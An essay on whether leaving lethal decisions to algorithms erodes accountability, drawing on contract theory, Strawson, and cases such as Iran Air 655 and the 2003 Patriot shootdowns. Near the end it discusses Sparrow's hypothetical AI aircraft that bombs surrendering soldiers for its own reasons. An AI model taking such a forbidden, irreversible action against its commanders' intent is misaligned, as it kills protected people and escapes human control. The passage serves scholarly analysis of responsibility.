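# Does leaving lethal decisions to algorithms erode shared moral accountability?

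## What accountability is and how it could rest on a social contract

Armies and police forces may lawfully kill people in situations where a private citizen would face a murder trial. The public may accept this power because somebody has to answer for each use of it. A general explains a bombing to ministers, an officer who shoots a suspect explains the shooting to investigators, and either may lose a job or go to prison. Over the past few decades, software has taken over parts of the decision to kill, and philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about how this affects accountability. Some think that handing the decision to an algorithm removes the person who answers for it, and that doing this often enough will weaken the habit of holding anyone to account. Others see little change, because people still write the rules, deploy the machines and run the institutions.

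The dispute concerns autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The last human act may therefore come hours before the death, when an operator switches the weapon on without knowing whom it will hit. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions which a person must approve, so the last human act is a decision about a particular target.

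### One mistaken strike

Suppose an air force bombs a house it mistook for a weapons store, killing a family of nine. An analyst had put the house on the target list because of an informant's forged document, which would have fooled anyone. A commander approved the strike but skipped a second check that standing orders require, and a pilot dropped the bomb.

All of them, including the forger, are causally responsible, since each did something that led to the deaths. But we can infer very little from that about what anyone deserves. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, breaking a tube of poison and killing her colleagues. She is a cause of their deaths, but few people would judge her as they would a scientist who dropped the tube on purpose.

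Blameworthiness means deserving blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts share three conditions for moral responsibility: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The analyst does not meet the knowledge condition, because she had no way to detect the forgery. The commander did not want the family dead, but he meets all three conditions because he could have ordered the check and knew what it was for.

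Accountability is a relation between people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes an actor who has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee or a board of inquiry, and it acts mostly after the event. If a board summons the analyst, the commander and the pilot, all three are accountable, even if the analyst is blameless and the board accepts her explanation. If no board ever sits, the commander could be blameworthy without being accountable. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality of an official who behaves in an answerable way. A commander with that virtue might volunteer a full explanation, but the argument over algorithms is mostly about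 whether anyone could make him give one.

Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm, and it can exist without blameworthiness. If the law of this imaginary country compensates every family that its air force bombs by mistake, the treasury owes money even when every officer acted correctly. Payment leaves other questions open, including whether anyone is to blame. In "Of Punishments, and Rewards", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that paying an injured person extinguishes that person's accusation but not the offender's crime.

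Writers use these words differently. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) uses "culpability" to mean blameworthiness and reserves "accountability" for people who experience an outcome as their own and therefore owe an explanation of it. Accountability in this sense is closer to a state of mind than to a formal process such as a board of inquiry, and either can exist without the other.

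If the commander instead switches on an autonomous weapon over the district and the weapon picks the house, he is still a cause of the deaths, and the treasury can still pay. A board can still summon him, and he can explain why he switched the weapon on, but perhaps not why it chose that house. Whether he is blameworthy depends on how much he could have foreseen. Using the weapon therefore changes little about causation and liability, but it makes blameworthiness and accountability harder to establish.

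### Power held on trust

Calling accountability a social contract can mean at least three things, the oldest of which is political. John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), treated a government as a kind of trustee. The legislature has "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", and when it plainly neglects those ends, it forfeits the trust and the power returns to the people who gave it. Locke held that the people decide whether rulers have broken the trust, since anyone who appoints a deputy must keep the power to discard him. He also argued that nobody has a right to destroy his own life, so nobody can give a ruler that right, and he denied that the legislature could be "absolutely arbitrary over the lives and fortunes of the people". On this view, soldiers and police kill as agents of a public that can demand an explanation and take the power back.

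A social contract need not include any of this. Four decades earlier, Hobbes had argued in *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* that subjects make their covenant with one another and that the ruler makes none with them. The ruler could not have contracted with the people as a single party, because they do not become one until the covenant is made. Separate contracts with each subject would be void, because every subject has authorised whatever the ruler does, so any supposed breach is the complainer's own act. And if ruler and subject disagree about whether a breach took place, no judge stands above them both, so only force can settle the dispute. Hobbes concluded that subjects can neither accuse the sovereign of injustice nor justly punish him. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the part of *Leviathan* that includes this chapter, he applied this reasoning even to the execution of an innocent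 subject, which he held to violate equity and the law of nature but to do the victim no injustice.

In Hobbes's state, officers answer to the sovereign, who appoints them and can punish them, but the sovereign does not answer to the public. Because a Hobbesian sovereign has made the public no promise, he would not break one by letting a machine choose targets. The view that the public could complain requires Locke's addition that the sovereign's power comes with conditions.

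One bad killing would not dissolve the kind of trust Locke described. He expected people to put up with great mistakes and inconvenient laws, and to act only after "a long train of Abuses" that all tend the same way. He thought injustice to "here and there an unfortunate Man" leaves most people unmoved unless it sets a precedent that threatens everyone. The trust would be gone once it was settled that the public could neither get an explanation from the people who kill in its name nor remove them from office. If ministers answered every inquiry by saying that the system had made the selection, and still kept their posts, that would be good evidence that the trust was gone.

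The trust reading does not easily explain why an army would be accountable to foreigners. A villager whom an army kills abroad never authorized that army and cannot vote its government out. Hobbes concluded that harming an innocent person who is not a subject is "no breach of the Law of Nature" if it benefits the commonwealth and violates no earlier covenant. A follower of Locke can reply that citizens may make decent treatment of foreigners one of the terms on which they lend their army its power, but the villager's protection then depends on what those citizens choose to demand. Some theorists of war appeal instead to a contract between the combatants of the two sides, but she is not obviously a party to that one either. Locke's model suits the police much better, because the police act in the name of most of the people they might shoot.

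### What each person can demand

Contract theories in moral philosophy apply across borders. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. The contract is a way of testing principles and requires no actual agreement. To test a principle, we compare the objections each affected person could raise against it with the objections people could raise against the alternatives.

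In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall explains accountability as answering to other people. He argues that a moral obligation is something others have the standing to demand of us, and that everybody has that standing equally. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can point out that her pain is bad, which gives him and any bystander the same reason to help end it. Or she can tell him to get off, which claims the authority to require it of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson similarly held that holding people accountable means demanding certain conduct of one another and responding adversely when someone falls short.

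One possible principle is that armies may use weapons whose choices no person will have to answer for. The villager's family can object that this leaves them with nobody to address their demand to. But other villagers might object to a ban if the weapons would hit fewer houses by mistake than human crews do. Scanlon's test does not settle in advance which objection is stronger, so a theory of accountability has to consider how accurate the weapons are.

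No number of unpunished deaths could dissolve a contract of this sort, because people keep their standing to demand an explanation even when others ignore it. But that standing could become useless if the bereaved had no one left to address, or if officials and the public stopped believing that anyone owed the bereaved an explanation. A critic of delegation who starts from Scanlon and Darwall has to mean one of these two things by "erosion".

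### A practice of resentment and excuse

The contract might also be a practice that people grow up in, without anyone having agreed to it, even hypothetically. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) begins from how much people care about the attitudes of others towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will feel real resentment only if he did it out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt all express or acknowledge a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. Strawson thought that holding people responsible consists largely in being prone to these reactions.

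Two kinds of plea can quiet resentment. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" excuse a person for one injury but leave him a full member of the moral community, open to resentment for the next. "He's only a child" takes him out of that community, at least for the time being. People then adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude towards him. They manage, treat, train or avoid him, and may fight him, but they "cannot reason with him".

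People can take only the objective attitude towards a targeting algorithm. Engineers can retrain it or withdraw it, but no one can quarrel with it. People can still resent those who work with the algorithm, but those workers gain new excuses, chiefly that they could not have known what the machine would pick. Accepting this excuse every time would in effect mean treating the whole organisation as something to repair. Strawson's account also covers the villager abroad more easily than Locke's does, because people feel indignation on behalf of others, and the demand this indignation expresses extends, "as we now think, towards all men".

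Strawson found it "practically inconceivable" that the practice would ever dissolve completely, since that would end human relationships as we know them. Several philosophers, including his son Galen Strawson, have doubted that people are so deeply committed to it. The elder Strawson's argument was about whether a theoretical belief, that all behaviour is determined, could make people give up resentment and blame. It leaves open whether an institution could gradually train them out of these reactions in one area of life, and he allowed "endless room for modification" inside the practice. He also tentatively suggested that indignation on behalf of others may be easier to set aside than personal resentment. Reactions to deaths in a distant war are mostly of that impersonal kind.

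The loss to look for is therefore local. People would hear of a wrongful killing and ask only what had gone wrong with the system, and the operators would feel no guilt. Some readers of Strawson, however, take him to hold that people are responsible because the practice of holding people responsible treats them that way, with no independent facts behind it. If that is right, a society that stopped blaming anyone for machine-selected deaths would be making no mistake by its own standards. Someone who calls the change a loss has to say what is lost, whether fairness to victims or care taken by the people who kill.

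### The argument in five premises

The case against delegation can now be stated in order.

1. Institutions may kill only if someone answers for the killing.
2. Answering requires an agent who can give reasons and bear consequences.
3. Algorithms cannot do both.
4. Delegating the decision to an algorithm removes the human who could.
5. Repeated delegation weakens the general expectation that someone will answer.

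The first four premises imply that institutions may not delegate the decision to kill. The fifth adds that habitually delegating it does damage beyond the individual case.

Hobbes would reject premise 1, at least for the sovereign. Even if the premise is right, answering for something does not imply guilt. Khomkhunsorn describes an attentive driver who, while keeping to the speed limit, kills a pedestrian who has run into the road. Nobody deserves blame for that death, but the driver can still owe the police an account of it.

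Premises 2 and 3 are fairly safe for now. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that holding something responsible is pointless if other people's reactions cannot affect it, and that they cannot affect present machines. They add that moral practices have changed before and may change again. A program that prints out reasons for its choice of target meets at most half of premise 2, and switching it off afterwards is only a repair.

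Premise 4 is the disputed one. Where soldiers use a decision-support system, it is false as it stands, because a person approves every target. The critic then has to show that the approval is so hurried or poorly informed that the person could not explain it to anybody. Where they use an autonomous weapon, no person chose the target, but someone switched the weapon on, and others tested and bought it. Whether these people are accountable depends largely on how much control someone needs over an outcome to answer for it. Khomkhunsorn borrows a distinction between full, direct control and partial or indirect control, and argues that the second kind is enough. By that standard, a commander who sends the weapon over a crowded district can deserve blame for what it does there, since the risk to life was foreseeable. Robert Sparrow, by contrast, has argued that no one can fairly be blamed for what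 a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 is a prediction about what large numbers of people will come to expect, so analysis of the concept of responsibility cannot confirm it.

### The single case and the practice

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Lauwaert and Oimann separate this from mere ignorance. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, somebody is to blame even though you will never find out who. A responsibility gap also differs from the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone to account when many people each contribute a little to an outcome. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open,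 someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

The erosion claim is that delegating lethal decisions weakens the general practice of holding people to account. This can be true even if there are no responsibility gaps. Suppose a careless person were behind every machine error, but inquiries routinely stopped at "system failure". People could gradually stop expecting anyone to answer for these errors. Khomkhunsorn holds a similar view. He denies that there is a gap in blameworthiness, but worries about people who rely on automation until they no longer see its results as their own.

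Gaps can also occur without erosion. After a real case in which nobody deserved blame, an air force might hold a public inquiry, withdraw the weapon and rewrite its rules, leaving its practice of accountability stronger than before. Locke distinguished a single mismanagement from a long train of abuses, and proving that one gap exists likewise does not show that accountability is eroding. To judge that, one would want to know how common inquiries, dismissals and prosecutions were to begin with, and whether they become rarer as delegation spreads.

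### Why spreading the blame can stop it working

Accountability is partly about what people deserve and partly about giving them a reason to take care. The second function can fail even while punishment continues. Suppose that a careless act, such as skipping a check, saves a person time and trouble worth 10, and that the punishment for it is a loss of 100. A self-interested person will take care if the chance of punishment is above 10%, because the expected loss is then greater than the gain. A single commander who faces an 18% chance of punishment has an expected loss of 18 from skipping the check, so will make it.

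Now suppose a programmer, a data supplier, a tester, a procurement officer and a commander share the work. Each gains 10 by being careless and faces an independent 4% chance of punishment. The expected loss for each is 4, so all five are careless. The chance that they all escape punishment is 0.96 to the fifth power, or about 82%, so someone is punished about 18% of the time.

That is the same 18% that kept the single commander from skipping the check. He is never punished because he never skips it, while the five keep skipping it and occasionally one of them goes to prison. A member of the public who judged by convictions would wrongly think the second arrangement was stricter.

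Deterrence can be restored, but both ways of doing it have drawbacks. Investigators could raise each contributor's chance of punishment above 10%, which would mean catching at least one of the five in more than 41% of cases where all were careless. Or legislators could leave the chance at 4% and raise the sanction above 250, which is harsh for someone responsible for only a fifth of a mistake. Hobbes held that a penalty smaller than the gain from a crime is really the "Price, or Redemption" of it. He compared the gain with the penalty itself, without accounting for the chance of escaping punishment. If we account for that chance, each of the five currently faces an expected penalty of 4 for a gain of 10.

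The example is about many people contributing to one result, so it applies to automation only to the extent that automation adds contributors or makes each of them harder to catch. It also assumes that people care only about the sanction. Strawson complained that theories of this kind mistake moral practices for mere tools for regulating behavior. The example is compatible with his point, since a contributor would take care even at 4% if he expected to feel guilt that he counted as a loss of more than 6. But he would feel that guilt only if he thought of the result as his own doing.

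## Who answered for deaths under orders, bureaucracy and automatic defences, 1945–2003

If leaving lethal decisions to algorithms erodes accountability, accountability for killing should have been stronger before learning machines existed. Several well-documented cases from 1945 to 2003 show who had to explain a wrongful death, who faced consequences for it and who paid compensation.

### Orders and offices

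The modern rule on obeying orders comes from the Nuremberg trial of leading Nazis. Under Article 8 of the tribunal's charter, agreed by the Allies in August 1945, a superior's orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce the sentence because of them. The judges wrote in their 1946 ruling that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". Under this test, a conscript who obeys with a pistol at his head has an excuse, but a general who signs an order to protect his career does not.

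Many of the Germans who shot civilians and prisoners of war said they would have been killed for refusing. In 1988 the historian David Kitterman published a study of more than 100 documented cases in which Germans had refused such orders. The Nazi regime executed none of them, although it threatened some and sent a few to concentration camps or combat units. Those who obeyed could hardly have known this at the time, so the finding only weakens their excuse.

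The Nuremberg rule deals only with the excuse that a person had no choice but to obey a criminal order. People who make that excuse usually knew what they were doing. The rule does not cover a plea of ignorance from someone who fired because a screen showed an incoming missile.

States have also applied the rule sparingly to their own soldiers. After American troops killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the US Army charged 26 men and convicted one, Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had followed his captain's orders. A court-martial sentenced him to life for murdering 22 people. He served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

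The political theorist Hannah Arendt attended the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she observed that a criminal court turns the cogs of a bureaucracy back into human beings, because it can try only persons. She was gloomier in *On Violence* (1970), which called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and argued that if tyranny is government that need not account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical kind, since there is nobody left to ask. The two remarks are compatible if a court eventually tries the officials. But Eichmann faced a court because Israeli agents had abducted him from Argentina, and the Nuremberg defendants did because their country had lost a war. Officials of an undefeated state are much less likely to be tried.

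In a 1980 article on ordinary government, the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands and rejected two common ways round it. One is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, which tends to become a ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" and stays in office. The other is to blame the whole organisation, which gives no individual in it a reason to behave differently. Thompson wanted to ask what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. His method is fair, but it requires an investigator with access to the files and the patience to go through them person by person.

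### Early warnings about computers

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* that machines might act too fast for their owners to control them. An operator may have the authority to stop a machine but lack the information to do so before it has finished. Wiener concluded that people who start such a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

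Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried more about whether people understood their computers than about how fast the computers were. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described large programs that many people had patched over many years, until nobody could say how they worked. He claimed that in Vietnam, officers with no idea what went on inside their computers had let them choose which hamlets to bomb. He thought the belief that technology develops inevitably was a tranquilliser for the conscience. He did not conclude that nobody was responsible, since people were still making choices behind the technology.

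In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The first was many hands. The second was bugs, which programmers treat as a natural feature of software, so no particular error seems to be anyone's fault. The third was the computer as scapegoat, where a clerk or manager blames the computer and the listener stops asking. The fourth was ownership without liability, because software companies claimed full property rights in their programs but used their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs did. Nissenbaum thought people could remove these barriers, for example by making producers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even without proof of carelessness.

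One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, it massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the manufacturer had tested it poorly, and hospital staff saw so many cryptic error messages that one operator had learned to ignore them. The engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

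In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies used the term "accountability sink" for a formal process that replaces someone's judgement and so leaves nobody to blame for the result. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on a KLM flight from Beijing without import papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry's instructions were to destroy them, and airport staff put them all into an industrial shredder. KLM later said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Whoever wrote the rule had probably never imagined such a case, and the staff who carried it out had no authority to overrule it.

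Some accountability sinks are useful. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had left a commuter plane waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she thought had happened and later testified in public, and nobody punished her. Investigators learned that the ground radar was out of service and that lights on a new terminal had blocked her view. Fear of prosecution might have kept her quiet, and firing her would have fixed neither problem. She was still accountable in Bovens's terms, because she explained herself to a forum. The squirrels' handlers could explain themselves too, but only by pointing to the rule. A process that spares people punishment does less damage if it gets a fuller explanation from them and somebody has the power to act on it.

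### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that could track many targets at once but could not identify types of aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis tracked the airliner accurately throughout. The error began when an operator briefly picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had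 to adjust the equipment's range by hand to follow a target and had left it set on the airfield. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but the crew kept the label, and the airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

The captain, Will Rogers, had meant to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, although the screen at his station showed it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed on the report without looking at his own display. Rogers had less than a minute to decide, and he turned the firing key.

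Aegis recorded the radar data and every button the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the tapes with the crew's memories. They found that the airliner had been climbing normally inside its assigned corridor. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person who is certain he faces an attack may reject information that does not fit.

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, upheld Captain Rogers's decision to fire but sent the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure. He thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive. He found no culpable conduct on board, held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and recommended dropping the letter.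 The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn, which left no formal sanction in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that President Reagan agreed with the findings. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship.

According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the navy had feared that Aegis would take the blame, but the investigation blamed the men instead. Their superiors then excused them because of stress and lack of time. Each step is defensible, but together they left no one on the American side at fault for 290 deaths. The designers also escaped lightly. Crowe recommended changing the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time, but did not ask who had approved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the crews of two nearby warships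 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information.

*Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a government legal opinion, records that the United States offered "for humanitarian reasons" to make *ex gratia* payments, which admit no legal duty, to the families of those killed on the airliner. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the airliner was shot down. The wider settlement came to $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the airliner case, according to an award of the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996). The money came from the US treasury, although the Pentagon had judged the shooting reasonable.

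### The Patriot shootdowns

With Aegis, the crew identified objects, but by 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile batteries did much of this automatically. The software compared an object's flight path with stored profiles and displayed a symbol showing how it had classified the object. The crew then had to decide whether to fire.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. They sent an electronic query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but narrower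 criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the airmen. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its crew could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still in transit. The board also found that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

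Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 over Iraq. Two batteries and a command centre had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made operators at the other sites more confident. Three agreeing reports are weak evidence if similar software makes the same mistake each time.

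The crews had reason to believe their screens. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of engagements. American Patriot units wrongly shot down two aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the 11 targets the units fired on.

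No one lost a job or went to prison over either incident. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that nobody had been charged or disciplined. The junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Central Command also decided against discipline in White's case. His father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young operators responsible.

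He may have been right. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the army researcher Hawley (2007) traced the shootdowns to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the crews' training did not include the warnings. Hawley called the underlying fault "undisciplined automation": designers automated what they could and left the operators to handle the rest, without checking whether they were able to. He wanted to help the army learn, not to assign more blame. His account makes a strong case for excusing the crews, but it also identifies other groups who might have had something to answer for.

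White's widow sued Raytheon, which made Patriot, because American law generally bars the families of service members from suing the government over deaths in service. Raytheon replied that the army had known and accepted the system's limits, and had itself concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. The army then declared the technical details and the rules of engagement to be state secrets. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, the federal judge, Stearns (2008), accepted that the family could make out an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without those secrets. The family recovered nothing from the suit, and no court could decide whether responsibility lay with Raytheon or with the operators, whom the military had declined to discipline.

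### Weapons that wait

Nobody makes a last-minute decision to set off an anti-personnel mine. A soldier buries it and leaves, and a farmer or a child sets it off, perhaps years after the war has ended. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month. Nobody had chosen these victims, so investigators had no decision to target them that they could examine.

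Governments responded by regulating the earlier decision to lay a mine. Under the Ottawa Convention of 1997, member states may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, must clear their minefields, and must punish people under their jurisdiction who break the ban. A commander can therefore answer for laying a mine even though he never chose a victim. The ban covers mines that explode at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", but not those a soldier sets off by command. Its main purpose was to protect civilians, but it also distinguishes weapons by whether a person chooses the victims. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia.

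### How much there was to erode

Before learning machines, investigators often explained wrongful killings in detail, but states seldom punished anyone for them. Automation was probably only part of the reason. In April 2002 an American pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, dropped a bomb on Canadian soldiers training in Afghanistan, killing four. No software had picked the target. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire hearing officer recommends against courts-martial* reports that the hearing officer found enough evidence to try both Schmidt and his flight lead, but recommended administrative action instead. Schmidt eventually received a reprimand and lost about $5,700 in pay.

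Schmidt was punished more severely than anyone was for the Patriot deaths. His superiors found that he had disregarded an instruction to hold fire, whereas Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. A critic of automation could point to the difference in punishment, but one comparison between cases with such different facts cannot show what the software contributed. Neither 1988 nor 2003 can serve as a baseline from before automation, because the crews in both years already relied on machines to know what was in the sky.

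Convictions were already rare, so their absence after a machine-selected death would be weak evidence that accountability had eroded. The same caution applies to later strikes, such as those in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021. Published explanations are a better indicator. The official accounts of the Iran Air and Tornado shootdowns were detailed enough for outsiders to dispute, and White's family got at least a summary. If armies stopped producing even these, or could no longer say why a weapon had fired, bereaved families would lose explanations they used to get.

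## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does, from 2004

The board that investigated the Tornado shootdown could examine the criteria the Patriot software had used to classify the aircraft as a missile, and say which narrower criteria would have been safer. People had written those criteria, so it made sense to ask whether they should have written better ones. Software that learns from experience may contain no written criteria. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a machine running such software does. He called this a responsibility gap.

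### How programmers lose control

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control an outcome, someone has to know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. With machines, this means being able to predict what the machine will do. The operating manual passes control from maker to user by describing what to expect. If a candle burns a house down in ordinary use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the loss.

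Now suppose the rover steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, experience that was not part of his program.

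Matthias traces this loss of control through successive ways of building software. A programmer who writes a conventional program can inspect every instruction, so she is responsible for any error. In a symbolic expert system, she writes facts and rules, and the software works out how to combine them. She can no longer follow every step, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so she can only run test cases and check its outputs.

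Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, goes further because the machine keeps learning while it works. Earlier tests no longer reliably predict its behavior, and the designer has to allow errors because the machine learns by making them. In genetic programming, a machine writes the code through simulated evolution. An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Matthias's examples include missile targeting systems. He describes the programmer at this stage as a "creator of software organisms".

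He thinks society must either stop using such machines or face a gap in responsibility. He considers the first option unrealistic because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control and automated diagnosis. A person also cannot always check the machine's work. He gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Nobody would need the program if every copy came with a pathologist. He concludes that moral practice and the law will have to change, but he does not say how.

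The weak point in Matthias's argument is his move from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had enough control to be responsible". A man who fires a rifle into a crowd with his eyes shut cannot predict whom he will hit, but we can blame him because he can foresee that he may hit someone. Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, saying that even if 97% of self-adjusting lifts run close to their best performance, that does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. This is true, but nobody can give such a guarantee for a bridge or a medicine either. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point", though it is the main point for a commander deciding whether to send a weapon over a crowded district.

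His argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning after deployment, and an army does not have to use those. It can train a network, stop the learning, and test the finished version. Its engineers could then estimate how often the weapon makes mistakes, though they could not predict when the next one would happen.

### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine knew the full situation and acted for reasons, not because of a malfunction or targeting error. It might have calculated that prisoners would be too great a burden to guard, or wanted to frighten onlookers or avenge other robots. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors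 would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the machine does it.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

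Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would if an artillery shell landed off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it misdescribes a weapon valued for choosing its own targets. The commander's orders influence such a machine without determining what it does, and the more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

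Punishing the machine, the only remaining candidate for blame, would make sense only if it could suffer and people took its suffering seriously enough to feel they had gravely wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person whose death in battle was as bad as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

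Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot, so the adults who send him into battle do not fully control him, but he does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, autonomous enough that other people are not responsible for what they do but not enough to be responsible themselves. An army could blame the commander anyway, but then it might punish him for something he could not control. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

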